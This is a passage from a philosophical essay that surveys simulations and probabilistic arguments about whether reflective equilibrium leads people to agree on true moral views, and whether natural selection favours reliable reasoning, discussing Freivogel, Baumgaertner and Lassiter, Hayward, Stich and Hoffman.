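
The rise from 7 to 31 percent partly reflects people removing contradictions from their own beliefs rather than moving toward each other. Freivogel counts a pair as incompatible if either person's own commitments are inconsistent, and random commitments often are. Compatible people may also have little in common, because one may have no opinion where the other has a firm one. Average similarity, measured by counting agreement sentence by sentence, rose only from 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 means identical views.

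For thirty of the random structures, Freivogel tried every possible starting point except having no opinions at all. A person can accept, deny or have no opinion on each of seven sentences, which leaves 2,186 starting points. In the median structure, 870 of these led to full equilibria, but only 22 of the equilibria were different. The results in this model clearly contradict critics' complaint that reflective equilibrium would justify almost anything, with as many endings as beginnings.

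Yet in all thirty structures, every sentence belonged to at least one full equilibrium, and so did its negation. The fact that a moral claim survives in one person's equilibrium is therefore no evidence that it is true, because its negation survives in someone else's. Freivogel plausibly argues that people who discovered such a disagreement would have reason to reconsider their views, but his simulations don't test this, because the simulated people never learn what anyone else thinks.

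He suspects that they come closer together because they all prefer simple theories that imply a lot, which leaves fewer theories to choose from. His other runs partly support this. With faithfulness weighted at 0.10, the share of compatible endings was 31 percent when systematicity was weighted at 0.20 or 0.35, and 57 percent when it was weighted at 0.55. But the pairs in that last group also started out more compatible. And since both people in a pair always had the same weights, the runs don't show what happens when one prefers simplicity and the other prefers to keep their starting convictions.

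A larger study gives reason not to read much into any one of these percentages. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants under a wide range of conditions. The results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences that they declined to draw general conclusions about how well the models perform. All of these models also leave out much of ordinary reasoning. In his dissertation, *Virtuously Circular* (2023), Freivogel notes that the framework has only deductive inference, so it cannot represent one moral claim making another more probable without entailing it.

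### Ten people with one principle each

In Beisbart and colleagues' model, a person surveys every possible theory at once. Real people usually consider one case at a time, as students do in an ethics seminar. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled this kind of reflection and found much less agreement.

They represent a case as a string of answers to yes-or-no questions. Suppose a rescuer harms one person to help others. Four questions might be whether the rescue saves several people, whether the victim was already in danger, whether the harm is a side effect, and whether the victim consented. In the case YYYN, the first three answers are yes but the victim did not consent. A principle consists of a center case, which is a model of what is acceptable, and a tolerance, which is the share of answers that can differ from the center case before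 the principle rejects a case. With YYYN at the center and a tolerance of 0.25, the principle accepts YYYN and the four cases that differ from it in one answer, and rejects the other eleven.

A person is in reflective equilibrium when they have sorted every case, and their principle covers all the cases they accept and none of those they reject. Accepting everything and rejecting everything both qualify trivially. Baumgaertner and Lassiter note that n features give 2^n possible center cases, each with n − 1 possible tolerances that let in some cases but not all, so there are (n − 1) × 2^n nontrivial equilibria. Their simulations used five features, which gives 4 × 32 = 128. If all of these were equally likely, two people would reach the same one less than 1 percent of the time.

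The simulated moral world is already very orderly. There are more than four billion ways to sort 32 cases into acceptable and unacceptable, but apart from the two trivial ones, the simulated people can settle on only 128.

Some cases come with an intuition that they are acceptable or unacceptable, and others come with none. When there is no intuition, or the intuition agrees with the principle, the person simply follows the principle. When the two conflict, they have four options:

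1. Suppress the intuition and follow the principle.
2. Postpone the case.
3. Change the center case.
4. Change the tolerance.

Suppose someone's principle has YYYN at its center and a tolerance of 0.25, and they then consider NYYY. The rescue saves only one person, but the victim consented, and it seems acceptable to them. NYYY differs from the center in two features, so it falls outside the principle. If they suppress the intuition, they go on accepting five of the sixteen possible cases. If they raise the tolerance to 0.5, they accept eleven. They could also include NYYY by moving the center one feature, to either YYYY or NYYN. The method gives no reason to prefer either move, but six of the sixteen cases are acceptable under one of the resulting principles and not the other.

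Baumgaertner and Lassiter call such moments choice points. In their model, a person cannot reopen a case once they have accepted or rejected it, and they can change their principle only in ways that respect all their earlier verdicts. A choice about NYYY therefore limits their options in the next difficult case, and the difference between two people who chose differently can keep growing.

Goodman's description of the method leaves people the same freedom, because he did not say whether they should give up the rule or the inference when the two conflict.

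### How much people have to share

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who reflected separately. Some mostly changed the center case when a conflict arose, some mostly changed the tolerance, and some chose among the four options at random. When the ten began with different principles, they ended with close to ten different equilibria on average. The best results for these groups were worse than the worst results for groups that began with a common principle.

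The rest of the study therefore concerns people who begin with the same principle. They still drifted apart, and they did so more when they had intuitions about more of the cases. This is surprising if intuitions are treated as evidence, because more evidence usually narrows a disagreement. But in this model an intuition has an effect only when it conflicts with the principle, and each conflict is another point at which people can choose differently. In most runs the researchers also assigned the intuitions at random. Hardly any principle could fit many random verdicts, so everyone had to give up some intuitions, and there were many ways to choose which.

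People who mostly changed the tolerance agreed more than those who mostly changed the center. This is unsurprising, because someone who never moves the center has only four tolerances to choose from. With this strategy, though, a person who starts with a low tolerance and meets several cases that seem unacceptable may lower it so far that they accept nothing, not even their own center case.

The groups often finished with one equilibrium or a few when their members mostly stuck to one strategy and shared five things: the starting principle, the habits for handling conflicts, the ranking of features by importance, the number of intuitions, and the order of the cases. Even then, a small element of chance in how members handled conflicts could lead them to different equilibria. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it would be extremely surprising if real people shared all five.

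They also considered whether people might agree because their intuitions follow a pattern. In some runs, a case could seem acceptable only if it had a certain feature, much as someone might find a sacrifice acceptable only if the victim consents. This helped people agree when they had intuitions about no more than a tenth of the cases, or about three out of 32. With more intuitions, it made no discernible difference. Having few intuitions also produces agreement that involves little reflection. People who share a principle and have no intuitions will sort every case the same way, because they simply apply the principle without reflecting on it.

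Kelly and McGrath, philosophers who doubt that reflective equilibrium is enough to justify a view, attributed disagreement to people's different starting points. These simulations show that disagreement can arise without those differences.

### Whether real people would do better

Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that because they chose their model's simplifications to help the method succeed, real people would do no better than simulated ones. Their argument holds for whether each person settles. The model removes the intuition from a postponed case before the person reconsiders it, and it never reopens a verdict, so every simulated person is sure to finish.

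The argument is weaker for agreement between people. If nobody can reopen a verdict, nobody can undo an early accident. In real life, someone who changed a principle to fit one odd case may later notice that the change has led to several bad verdicts, and reverse it. Whether such reversals would bring people closer to agreement depends on what they do next, which we cannot learn from the model. Baumgaertner and Lassiter allow in a note that messier conditions might somehow promote agreement.

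Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people also have no reason to prefer one center case to another, apart from the ranking of features in some runs. A real person choosing between YYYY and NYYN would ask why consent matters, or whether the number of people saved matters more. Their background beliefs might settle the question, and other people might share those beliefs. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, background theories can be built into the logical relations. Freivogel's simulated pairs shared those relations, which may help explain why they agreed more often than Baumgaertner and Lassiter's groups. The models differ in too many other ways to be sure, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against ranking them.

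Unlike the simulated people in these models, real people also talk to one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter point to courts, where judges try to keep their rulings consistent with earlier decisions on the same subject. In a later model, they let simulated people announce their verdicts to those they are connected to. When a person's intuition conflicts with their principle, other people's verdicts can determine which prevails. *Precedent and interpersonal convergence in the method of reflective equilibrium*, an abstract of this work, describes four kinds of network, ranging from no connections to everyone being connected. More connections made a single shared equilibrium more likely but did not guarantee it.

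Following precedent can produce agreement even if the first verdict was arbitrary. If the first person to consider NYYY had suppressed their intuition, the others would have had some reason to reject the case too, and the group might have settled on a different principle with equal confidence. Like Huemer's witnesses who agreed on a license plate beforehand, people who follow one another's verdicts provide less evidence than the same number of people judging independently. This may be acceptable in a legal system, which needs predictable rulings as well as correct ones.

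Richard Lohse has used a version of Beisbart and colleagues' model to study a more limited kind of agreement, in which, as Rawls hoped, citizens with different religions and philosophies accept the same political conception of justice for their own reasons. According to Brun and colleagues, Lohse's simulated citizens reflect independently and change their views piece by piece, and they are more likely to share a conception of justice if more of their moral doctrines imply it. People might therefore agree about religious toleration while disagreeing about why it matters. But we learn more from this result about the doctrines people start with than about what reflection adds.

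Folke Tersman argues that if two people who are equally well placed to judge disagree about a verdict, neither should count it as a considered judgment, so neither should start from it when reflecting. People are then less likely to reach radically different views, because they have set aside many of the judgments that would have led them apart. But Tersman admits that with fewer judgments to start from, people have less to help them choose between rival principles, and even one person's reflection is more likely to have several possible outcomes.

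## When a settled view is evidence of truth

Tersman's proposal brings people closer to agreement by setting aside much of what divides them. But even if everyone reached the same moral view through reflection, they could all be wrong. Premise 2 of the argument for hope therefore requires that the starting judgments and the standards of correction be better than chance and not share a bias.

### Agreeing on a mistake

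People could settle, agree and still be wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a correct share of income to give to strangers in need, and it is 10 percent. One person starts out believing it is 20 percent and another believes it is 4 percent, so their errors are +10 and −6 percentage points. Each round of reflection halves the error but also adds one point, because both people's standards of correction lean slightly toward giving more. An error e therefore becomes 0.5e + 1 after each round.

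| Rounds of reflection | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 16 |
| 1 | 16% | 8% | 8 |
| 2 | 14% | 10% | 4 |
| 3 | 13% | 11% | 2 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 11.5% | 1 |

Both people approach 12 percent, where the error is +2. This is a fixed point, because halving an error of 2 and adding 1 gives 2 again. After ten rounds, both are within 0.01 percentage points of it. They can see that their revisions are getting smaller and that they increasingly agree, but neither can see the error. The second person holds the correct view after two rounds, and further reflection moves them away from it.

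If each round of reflection turns an error e into ae + b, where a is between 0 and 1, everyone's error approaches b/(1 − a), wherever they began. The final error depends only on the standards of correction, and a small bias in them can produce a large error if correction is weak. If each round removed only a tenth of the error and added one point, both people would end up ten points too high. Starting judgments probably have a more lasting effect in real reflection, since the simulated people often ended in different places. If so, a bias in those judgments can last too.

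### Counting votes

Agreement can nevertheless be strong evidence. Suppose 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a probability of 0.6 of being right. On average about 61 of them are right, and the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.4 instead, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. An observer who didn't know the answer could not tell these two groups apart, because in both about 60 people typically outvote about 40.

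Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, compares moral intuition with a coin toss. He imagines two men who want only to do what is right. Jeb considers the facts and asks himself whether an act seems right, while Matt tosses a coin. Killoren asks whether there is any good reason to think Jeb does no better than Matt. Even a very small advantage could matter. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 50.1 percent of the time has no grounds for believing the next toss will be heads, but has a reason to bet on it. If a million people were each right 50.1 percent of the time, independently of one another, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

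Jeb can't find out how reliable he is by asking whether his intuitions seem sensible because, as Killoren points out, people find their own intuitions plausible whatever process produces them. Killoren thinks this would make it hard to show that intuition is worthless just by studying its psychology. But it also means that the plausibility of Jeb's intuitions is no evidence that he is in the first group of voters rather than the second.

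A shared bias changes the result even if people are right more often than not. Suppose again that each of the 101 people is right 60 percent of the time overall, but a shared bias lowers each person's chance of being right to 30 percent on a third of the questions. On the rest, it is 75 percent. The majority is then almost always wrong on the first kind of question and almost always right on the second, so it is right about 67 percent of the time instead of 98. Adding more people doesn't help. Looking at the size of the majority doesn't help either, because about 71 people agree on the wrong answer to a typical biased question, and about 76 agree on the right answer to a typical unbiased one.

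### When agreement raises probability

Luc Bovens, Stephan Hartmann and Erik Olsson have used probability theory to study when claims that fit together are more likely to be true. They found that agreement between sources makes what they report more probable only if each source is somewhat credible on its own and somewhat independent of the others.

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a source reports it 60 percent of the time if it is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false. One report multiplies the odds in the claim's favor by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which raises its probability from 50 to 60 percent. A second independent report raises it to 69 percent, and ten raise it to 98 percent. But if nine of the ten sources copied the tenth, all ten reports count as one, and the probability is 60 percent. If sources are just as likely to report the claim when it is false as when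 it is true, even ten independent reports leave the probability at 50 percent.

Huemer's detective, who trusted the two witnesses because they reported the same license plate number, was relying on both conditions. If two people who saw nothing happened to make up the same number, that number would be no more likely to be right than any other. The detective can trust the match because each witness may well have seen the car, and because they didn't confer.

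Kauppinen and Hirvelä apply this result to reflective equilibrium. False beliefs can support and explain one another as well as true ones. Someone may think one job candidate is better than another because of a prejudice, and also believe that they have no prejudices. The two beliefs fit together, and because of the second, the person is unlikely to correct the first. Kauppinen and Hirvelä therefore agree with Brandt that people need some reason to trust their starting judgments besides how well those judgments fit together. If they have such a reason, coherence can make the judgments more credible.

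Defenders of the method have suggested several sources for this initial credibility. Some think that whatever seems true to a person deserves the benefit of the doubt. That may make it reasonable to hold a belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is likely to be true, as premise 2 requires. Ralph Wedgwood argues that some of a person's ethical intuitions must be reliable, because otherwise the person would not have ethical concepts. If so, the starting points include some truth, but the argument doesn't show how much.

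Independence is also a problem within one person's reflection. A detective who edited the witnesses' statements until they matched could not cite the match as evidence. People who seek reflective equilibrium do something similar when they revise their judgments and principles until they fit together. A fit between judgments formed separately is better evidence than one produced by revision, so the coherence of a person's view counts for more if they gave up only a few doubtful judgments to reach it than if they changed half of what they believed.

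### Intuitions with one evolutionary history

Humans share a long evolutionary history, which bears on both conditions. Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, argues that this history probably left people with a mixture of true and false moral beliefs. He reasons that if morality has much to do with cooperation and care for others, as most people suppose, then selection for cooperative dispositions also pushed people toward some moral truths. One could object that this argument assumes part of its conclusion. Hayward replies that people make a similar assumption when they explain why their eyes are reliable, since that explanation works only if the visible world is roughly as it appears.

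However, selection would also have favored some dispositions that most people now consider immoral. Hayward's example is nepotism, which would have helped our ancestors reproduce, whereas a commitment to global justice would have been a disadvantage. Many of our ancestors accepted nepotism as legitimate. He concludes that people today should expect to have made similar mistakes, unless something has corrected them. If Hayward is right, human intuitions may resemble the voters with the common bias, who did well overall but badly on one kind of question.

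Agreement is stronger evidence when people's mistakes are independent, as vision shows. All human eyes have the same evolutionary origin, yet if ten people say there is a tree in the field, their agreement is good evidence. Their mistakes mostly have separate causes, such as a poor angle or a moment's inattention, so ten people rarely make the same one. But in the Müller-Lyer illusion, most people see one of two equal lines as longer because the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward. Asking another thousand people would not help, because the mistake comes from something they have in common. A ruler would show that the lines are equal, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for moral questions.

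Shared ancestry therefore weakens moral agreement as evidence only where people have inherited the same bias. If nearly everyone thinks their own children matter more than strangers' children, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's judgment, because natural selection would have produced the conviction in all of them whether or not it was true. Agreement is stronger evidence between people whose biases favor different conclusions, such as when the winners and losers from an arrangement both judge it unfair.

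### A duty to kill at random

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?*, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) give an extreme example of bad starting points, a person whose considered judgments include that one is morally required to kill at random now and then. This person applies the method of reflective equilibrium without making any mistakes, and the judgment survives. Kelly and McGrath conclude that following the method faithfully can leave a person with unreasonable beliefs. This is a stronger objection than that the method can miss the truth, which a realist should expect of any method.

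One reply is that the judgment that there is a duty to kill would not survive in a wide equilibrium, because the person would also have to consider theories about where such a strange conviction might come from. Yuri Cath, whose reply Kauppinen and Hirvelä discuss, argues that a person would discard one or two terrible judgments because they clashed with the rest. To keep this one, someone would need a whole set of bad judgments, and probably bad background theories too. Cath doubts that such a person would be unreasonable, as opposed to just very wrong.

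This is a fair defense of the person, but it doesn't support premise 2, which is about truth. Someone who reasonably reaches a terrible conclusion still has a false settled view. Wide equilibrium protects people from isolated errors, because they have many sound beliefs to correct them with, but it protects them less from errors that also run through their background theories. Kelly and McGrath argue that people could consider every feasible moral view and every reasonable argument and still end up with substantially different moralities.

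The other reply is to restrict the starting points to judgments that the person is justified in making. Kauppinen and Hirvelä favor a version in which a judgment counts as considered only if the person formed it in a generally reliable way, whether or not they think it is reliable. This would probably exclude the duty to kill. But people can be wrong about which of their judgments pass this test, so they can believe they are in reflective equilibrium when they are not. The restriction also means that something other than reflective equilibrium has to make the starting judgments reliable, and the method's reliability depends on theirs.

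People cannot simply select the judgments that seem most plausible to them. Hayward notes that a medieval samurai might find judgments about honor more compelling than judgments about kindness. If he started only from the most compelling ones, he might throw out the beliefs about altruism that he shares with us and keep his worst beliefs. Hayward adds that if false moral beliefs often helped people survive, natural selection would probably not have favored a reliable ability to detect them.

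Kauppinen and Hirvelä think reflection can still be worthwhile for someone with bad starting points. They compare Anna, who believes in a duty to kill at random after examining that belief as thoroughly as anyone could, with Bella, who holds the same belief without having reflected. Both beliefs are false and unjustified, but only Anna has inquired responsibly. They recommend reflective equilibrium mainly as a way to understand why something is right or wrong and to explain it to others. It may not be necessary for knowledge, since a person can know that it is wrong to bomb harmless civilians while accepting a moral theory that implies otherwise. If that person cares more about the theory than the judgment, reflection could even make them lose that knowledge, as happened to the person who reached 10 percent and went on to 12.

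### Whether moral truth is free of conflict

Hayward thinks reflection would be an unreliable guide to moral truth even for people whose starting points were fairly good. He is arguing against non-naturalist moral realism, the view that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, are not facts about the natural world, and cause nothing to happen. Reflection tends to favor views that are coherent and free of conflict, and Hayward sees no reason to expect moral truths of this kind to have those features.

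Judging one value by another can mislead, because a true value can look bad from the standpoint of a different true value. Someone who cares about equality may dislike an insistence on liberty, and someone who cares about impartial justice may regret that parents favor their own children. Neither reaction shows that liberty or parental love is unimportant.

Checking for logical contradictions is safer, since contradictory claims can't both be true. Hayward objects that this check removes very little. For example, someone might hold that one has a reason to produce the best consequences and a reason not to lie. If a lie would save someone's life, they would conclude that there is a reason to lie and a reason not to. These reasons conflict, but there is no contradiction, because both can exist together. A contradiction arises only if someone holds a much stronger view, such as that there is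 never any reason to lie. Even people who think lying is always wrong usually admit that something can count in its favor.

Philosophers who want to go further usually appeal to simplicity and system. Scientists also prefer simple theories, but they can point to cases where this preference led to theories that turned out to be true. Hayward sees no reason to think this record carries over to ethics. The belief that moral truth must be simple is itself a belief about morality, and people have no better evidence for it than for the judgments they would give up to keep it. If someone believes that morality is simple but also holds many moral beliefs that don't fit a simple theory, the easiest way to restore consistency is to stop believing that morality is simple.

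This objection applies to Freivogel's trolley example. The simulated person gave up the verdict that a bystander may divert the trolley, because one general principle scored better than three separate ones. The principle and the verdict contradicted each other, so the person had to give one up, and Hayward's point about harmless conflicts is less relevant here. Many disputes are like this, because people want to know what they may do, all things considered, and not only which reasons bear on it. But a preference for simplicity, not logic, determined which one to give up, and Hayward asks why anyone should think that preference leads to the truth. If everyone has the same preference, it could also lead them to agree for a reason unrelated to morality, like the extra point in each round of the example about giving.

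Hayward concludes that if moral truth is what non-naturalists say it is, philosophers' systems are no more likely to be true than views based on instinct or tradition. But most people find it hard to deny that reflection improves moral views. Hayward suggests that reflection improves them in other ways, because a coherent morality is easier to apply, explain to others and live by. That would make sense if ethics were a practical tool, or if moral truth were simply whatever rational people could accept after reflection.

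His argument against treating coherence by itself as a sign of truth is strong, but it covers only methods that use some moral beliefs to assess others or look for a tidy system. Huemer's undercutting defeaters work differently. Oona set aside her belief about the economy because she noticed that envy might have caused it, not to make her morality simpler. She still relied on a moral assumption about whether envy is a good guide to justice. But if that assumption is better than chance, discounting a belief because of its source can bring a person closer to the truth, even if the truth is full of conflict.

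### When the endpoint is correct by definition

Idealizing subjectivists think that ideal reflection determines what is valuable, so they can accept nearly all of this and deny that it is a problem. If the two people in the example about giving were reflecting ideally, 12 percent would not be two points too high, because nothing apart from their reflection makes 10 percent correct. If the person who believes in killing at random still believed in it after ideal reflection, they would not have missed any further fact. Many people would consider this a serious objection to the view.

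Premise 2 now looks true by definition, but only if it is clear which kind of reflection is ideal. One procedure might give Oona all the relevant facts and let her think alone. Another might have her argue for years with people who disagree with her. Suppose e now measures only the distance between her view of how much to give and 10 percent. If each round of the first procedure turns e into 0.5e + 1 and each round of the second turns it into 0.5e − 1, the first leads her to 12 percent and the second to 8. A realist could say that the better procedure is the one that ends closer to the truth, even if nobody knows which one that is. A subjectivist can't say this, because on their view there is no correct answer until the procedure has been chosen.

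Requiring full information would rule out mistakes such as supporting a charity that doesn't exist. But Oona could know every fact about the American economy and still be unsure how to weigh hard work against need. The order in which she learned the facts might also affect her answer. Spending a year with struggling business owners and then a year with unemployed workers might leave her with different values than the same two years in reverse. A mind that could hold every relevant fact at once would also be so unlike hers that she might reasonably wonder why its preferences should count as her own.

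The subjectivist could say that the ideal procedure is whichever one Oona now endorses. But she may be torn between procedures, just as she is torn between principles, or she may change her mind when she sees where a procedure leads. It is also unclear why her views on how to reflect should overrule her other values. If envy tends to lead people away from the truth about justice, a realist can explain why Oona's distrust of her envy should win, but a subjectivist can't give that explanation. Oona resents the economic system and disapproves of her resentment, but the fact that her disapproval is about her resentment doesn't show that it represents her better. She could just as well keep the resentment and give up the disapproval.

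Saying that the right procedure is the one Oona would choose after ideal reflection doesn't help much, because this uses the idea it is supposed to explain. Her approval of a procedure after going through it is not enough to show that it is right either. A procedure that turned her into a fanatic would probably also leave her grateful for what she believed she had learned.

Whether all reasonable procedures lead to the same result is an empirical question, and the simulations give subjectivists little reason to expect that they do. A subjectivist could more modestly accept that a person's values are partly indeterminate. If every reasonable procedure leads Oona to a figure between 8 and 12 percent, there may be no fact about which figure is correct for her, but it would still be a mistake for her to give 40. Her present judgments can then be evidence about which figures lie outside that range.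 Within it, she may have to choose which kind of reflection to trust, and her choice would help determine what her values are.

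## Whether natural selection removes unreliable reasoners

Oona's present judgments are evidence only if they are better than chance. According to Premise 3 of the argument for hope, we can expect human standards of reasoning to be better than chance because people who reasoned badly left fewer descendants. The premise is easiest to test on beliefs about food, danger and logic, because people usually agree about what counts as a mistake in those areas.

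### Quine's argument

The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the idea its best-known form in *Natural Kinds* (1969). He argued that every reasonable expectation depends on resemblance, because we expect similar causes to have similar effects. But any two things are alike in some ways and different in others. Someone who falls ill after eating a small red berry picked near water could learn to avoid red berries, small berries, or anything that grows near water. What they learn depends on which resemblances strike them as important. They can't have learned their whole sense of similarity from experience, because they need some of it to learn from experience at all.

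Quine thought that people are born with a sense of similarity, and that natural selection explains why it works. If creatures inherit this sense, those who make good predictions with it will tend to have more offspring. Creatures that are always wrong in their inductions, he wrote, have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind." Yudkowsky's beings with the backward rule would keep eating the berries that had poisoned them and would soon die.

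The argument is circular as a defense of induction because the evidence for evolution is itself inductive. But someone who already accepts biology can use the argument to explain why their expectations usually come true. Quine also didn't think the inborn sense of similarity was always right. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes how it changes as people grow up and how science eventually replaces it with standards based on theory. For example, biologists class whales with cows, even though whales look like fish.

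In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, Schechter uses dice to illustrate what selection can explain. Suppose someone rolls many sets of five dice, each set a different color, and throws away every set that doesn't come up all sixes. Discarding sets explains why all the remaining ones show sixes, but not why a particular set, such as the blue one, came up all sixes, which was luck. Selection likewise works only on the variation that chance supplies. It also favors traits that lead to more offspring, so it favors accuracy only where being accurate leads to more offspring.

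### Useful mistakes

The philosopher Stephen Stich denied that natural selection generally removes unreliable reasoners. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), he replied to people who thought that evolution guaranteed human rationality. They argued that true beliefs help an organism cope with its surroundings, so selection favors ways of reasoning that generally yield true beliefs, and these ways of reasoning are rational.

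Stich's counterexample comes from experiments by John Garcia and his coworkers, who gave rats distinctively flavored food or water and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided the flavor. Other laboratories found the same effect even when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage or food pellets of a particular size. If they had eaten two foods before falling ill, their aversion depended more on which food was new to them than on which they had eaten last.

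If the rats believed the food had made them ill, they were wrong, because the radiation had. Stich suspected that wild rats would often be wrong too, since many illnesses come from viruses and bacteria that don't spread through food, though he knew of no study of what makes wild rats ill. The rule could still help rats survive, because a rat that refuses a harmless food can usually eat something else, but may die if it eats the same poison twice.

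An invented example shows how much useful beliefs can differ from true ones. Suppose a creature hears a rustle in the grass, and 5 percent of rustles come from a predator. Fleeing always uses 1 unit of energy. If the creature stays, it loses 100 units, but only if there is a predator.

| Creature | How often it is right | Average cost per rustle |
|---|---|---|
| Never believes there is a predator | 95% | 5 |
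| Always believes there is a predator | 5% | 1 |
| Sniffs the air, misses one predator in five and never gives a false alarm | 99% | 1.04 |
| Is never wrong | 100% | 0.05 |

The creature that always believes a rustle is a predator is wrong 95 percent of the time, yet it does slightly better than the one that sniffs the air and is right 99 percent of the time. A creature that knows the odds works out that staying would mean an average loss of 5 and fleeing a loss of 1, so it also flees from every rustle and does exactly as well as the first.

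If m is the share of predators that a creature misses and f is the share of harmless rustles that it flees from, its average cost is

0.05 + 4.95m + 0.95f.

Making either kind of mistake less often reduces the total harm if the rate of the other stays the same. Roche and Sober prove a more general version of this in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*. When creatures face the same question with the same consequences, and each does better by believing the truth, lower error rates make them fitter. Selection favors accuracy in this sense. But a creature can also gain by accepting many minor mistakes to avoid a few serious ones, and this can make it wrong most of the time.

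Roche and Sober then describe two frogs that classify what they see differently. The first can't tell flies from airgun pellets, so whenever it sees either, it believes "fly or pellet" and eats it. Its beliefs are always true, but only because they are too vague to help it choose what to eat. The second tries to tell flies from pellets, often fails, and eats only what it takes for a fly. In one of their numerical examples, pellets are five times as common as flies, and a frog loses 80 by swallowing a pellet and gains 2 by eating a fly. The second frog would do better than the first even if it confused flies and pellets 99 percent of the time, because refusing a few pellets would save it more than it lost by refusing nearly all the flies.

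These examples show that selection doesn't guarantee true beliefs, but Garcia's rats may not have had false ones. A rat that believed the new food *might* have made it ill, and avoided it as a precaution, would have behaved the same way. Likewise, the creature that knew the odds behaved exactly like the one that was sure there was a predator. We would have to see how the belief affects a real animal's other behavior to find out which of the two it resembles.

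### A second use for the same belief

Fleeing from a rustle is worthwhile if the chance of a predator is more than 1 percent, because fleeing does a hundredth of the harm that the predator would. A creature that put the chance anywhere between 1 and 100 percent would therefore flee, so selection for fleeing alone could not favor one of these beliefs over another.

Suppose the creature was gathering berries when it heard the noise and has to decide whether to return to the patch. It loses 100 if it returns and a predator made the noise, and 10 if it gives up the patch. A creature that is certain there was a predator gives up the patch and loses 10, while one that knows the odds goes back and loses 5 on average. Including the loss from fleeing, the first loses 11 per rustle and the second loses an average of 6.

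A precaution is worth taking if the chance of the danger is greater than the loss the precaution causes divided by the loss it prevents. The creature should therefore give up the patch only if it thinks the chance of a predator is above 10 percent, so only beliefs between 1 and 10 percent lead to the best choice in both decisions. If another precaution that prevents the same loss causes a loss of 3, the range narrows to between 3 and 10 percent. Each further decision about a precaution that causes a different loss can rule out more of the beliefs far from the true figure of 5 percent.

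A creature could do without an accurate belief by having a separate habit for each decision, such as always fleeing and always going back. It would act as if it were sure of a predator at one moment and sure there was none the next. This works as long as the losses from each choice never change. But suppose the loss from giving up the patch is 2 in summer, when there are plenty of other berries, and 20 in winter. The creature should then give it up in summer and keep it in winter, which requires another habit. It would need still more habits as its circumstances varied, whereas one estimate of the odds of a predator would work for every decision.

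The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in the 1990s that the function of cognition is to help organisms deal with complex environments. He called this the environmental complexity thesis. He used "complexity" to mean variety, so an environment is complex if it can be in many different states. An animal gains nothing by tracking a difference that doesn't affect what it should do. If the difference does matter, the animal also needs signs of it reliable enough to justify changing its behavior.

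In the rustle example, 4.95m + 0.95f must be less than 0.95 for a creature that relies on a scent to do better than one that always flees. Here m is the share of predators the scent fails to reveal, and f is the share of harmless rustles that cause a false alarm. If the scent fails to reveal one predator in five, relying on it is worse than always fleeing, even if it never gives a false alarm. If it fails to reveal one in ten, relying on it is better as long as it gives false alarms for fewer than about 48 percent of harmless rustles. An animal may do best with a fixed response if its environment is constant or lacks good signs of change. On Godfrey-Smith's view, we should therefore expect selection to favor thinking only in some environments.

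### "Fitness beats truth"

The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks selection works against accuracy even in perception. Many theorists disagree, and *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) summarizes their view that natural selection has shaped perception to present structures that exist whether or not anyone observes them. On Hoffman's interface theory of perception, what we see is more like a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon helps someone open a file, although nothing in the computer is blue and rectangular in that way. In *Objects of consciousness*, he and the mathematician Chetan Prakash argue that something in the world similarly makes a person see a lion, but almost surely doesn't resemble one.

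They and their colleagues support this view with the "fitness beats truth" theorem. *Functional contextual implementation of an evolutionary, entropy-based, and embodied free energy framework* describes the two strategies that the theorem compares for choosing, for instance, between territories. With the truth strategy, a creature takes each sensation as a sign of the single most probable state of the world, then chooses the territory with the highest payoff in that state. With the fitness-only strategy, it weights each territory's payoff in every possible state by the probability of that state, then chooses the territory with the highest expected payoff.

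If |X| is the number of different perceptions the creature can have, the probability that the fitness-only strategy does strictly better is at least

(|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1),

a formula that also appears in *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents*. The probability is taken over all possible ways of assigning payoffs and initial probabilities to states of the world. With 11 perceptions it is at least 80 percent, and with 101 it is at least 98 percent. With two, like a single-celled creature that can only tell light from dark, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem implies nothing.

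The theorem's definition of truth includes only the most probable state of the world and leaves out how likely the other states are. In the rustle example, the most probable state is "no predator", so a creature with the truth strategy stays and loses 5 on average. A creature with the fitness-only strategy takes the 5 percent chance of a predator into account, flees and loses 1. It does better because it uses more accurate information about the world. The theorem shows that a creature does worse if it acts on its best guess and ignores the chance that the guess is wrong, and no creature gains by misjudging the odds.

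Hoffman could reply that the creature doesn't need to know the odds. Selection might give it a perception that means "flee" and contains no information about what made the noise. That would work if whether to flee were the only thing it had to decide.

The theorem also gives weight to payoffs that bear little relation to the structure of the world. For example, slightly salty water might be deadly, slightly saltier water ideal, and still saltier water deadly again. In nature, similar amounts of salt usually have similar effects. If they didn't, it would be hard to see why an animal should perceive saltiness. This weakens the theorem as a guide to real animals, but Hoffman's group also ran simulations in which similar quantities did have similar payoffs, and perception still became inaccurate.

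### Many goals and one way of seeing

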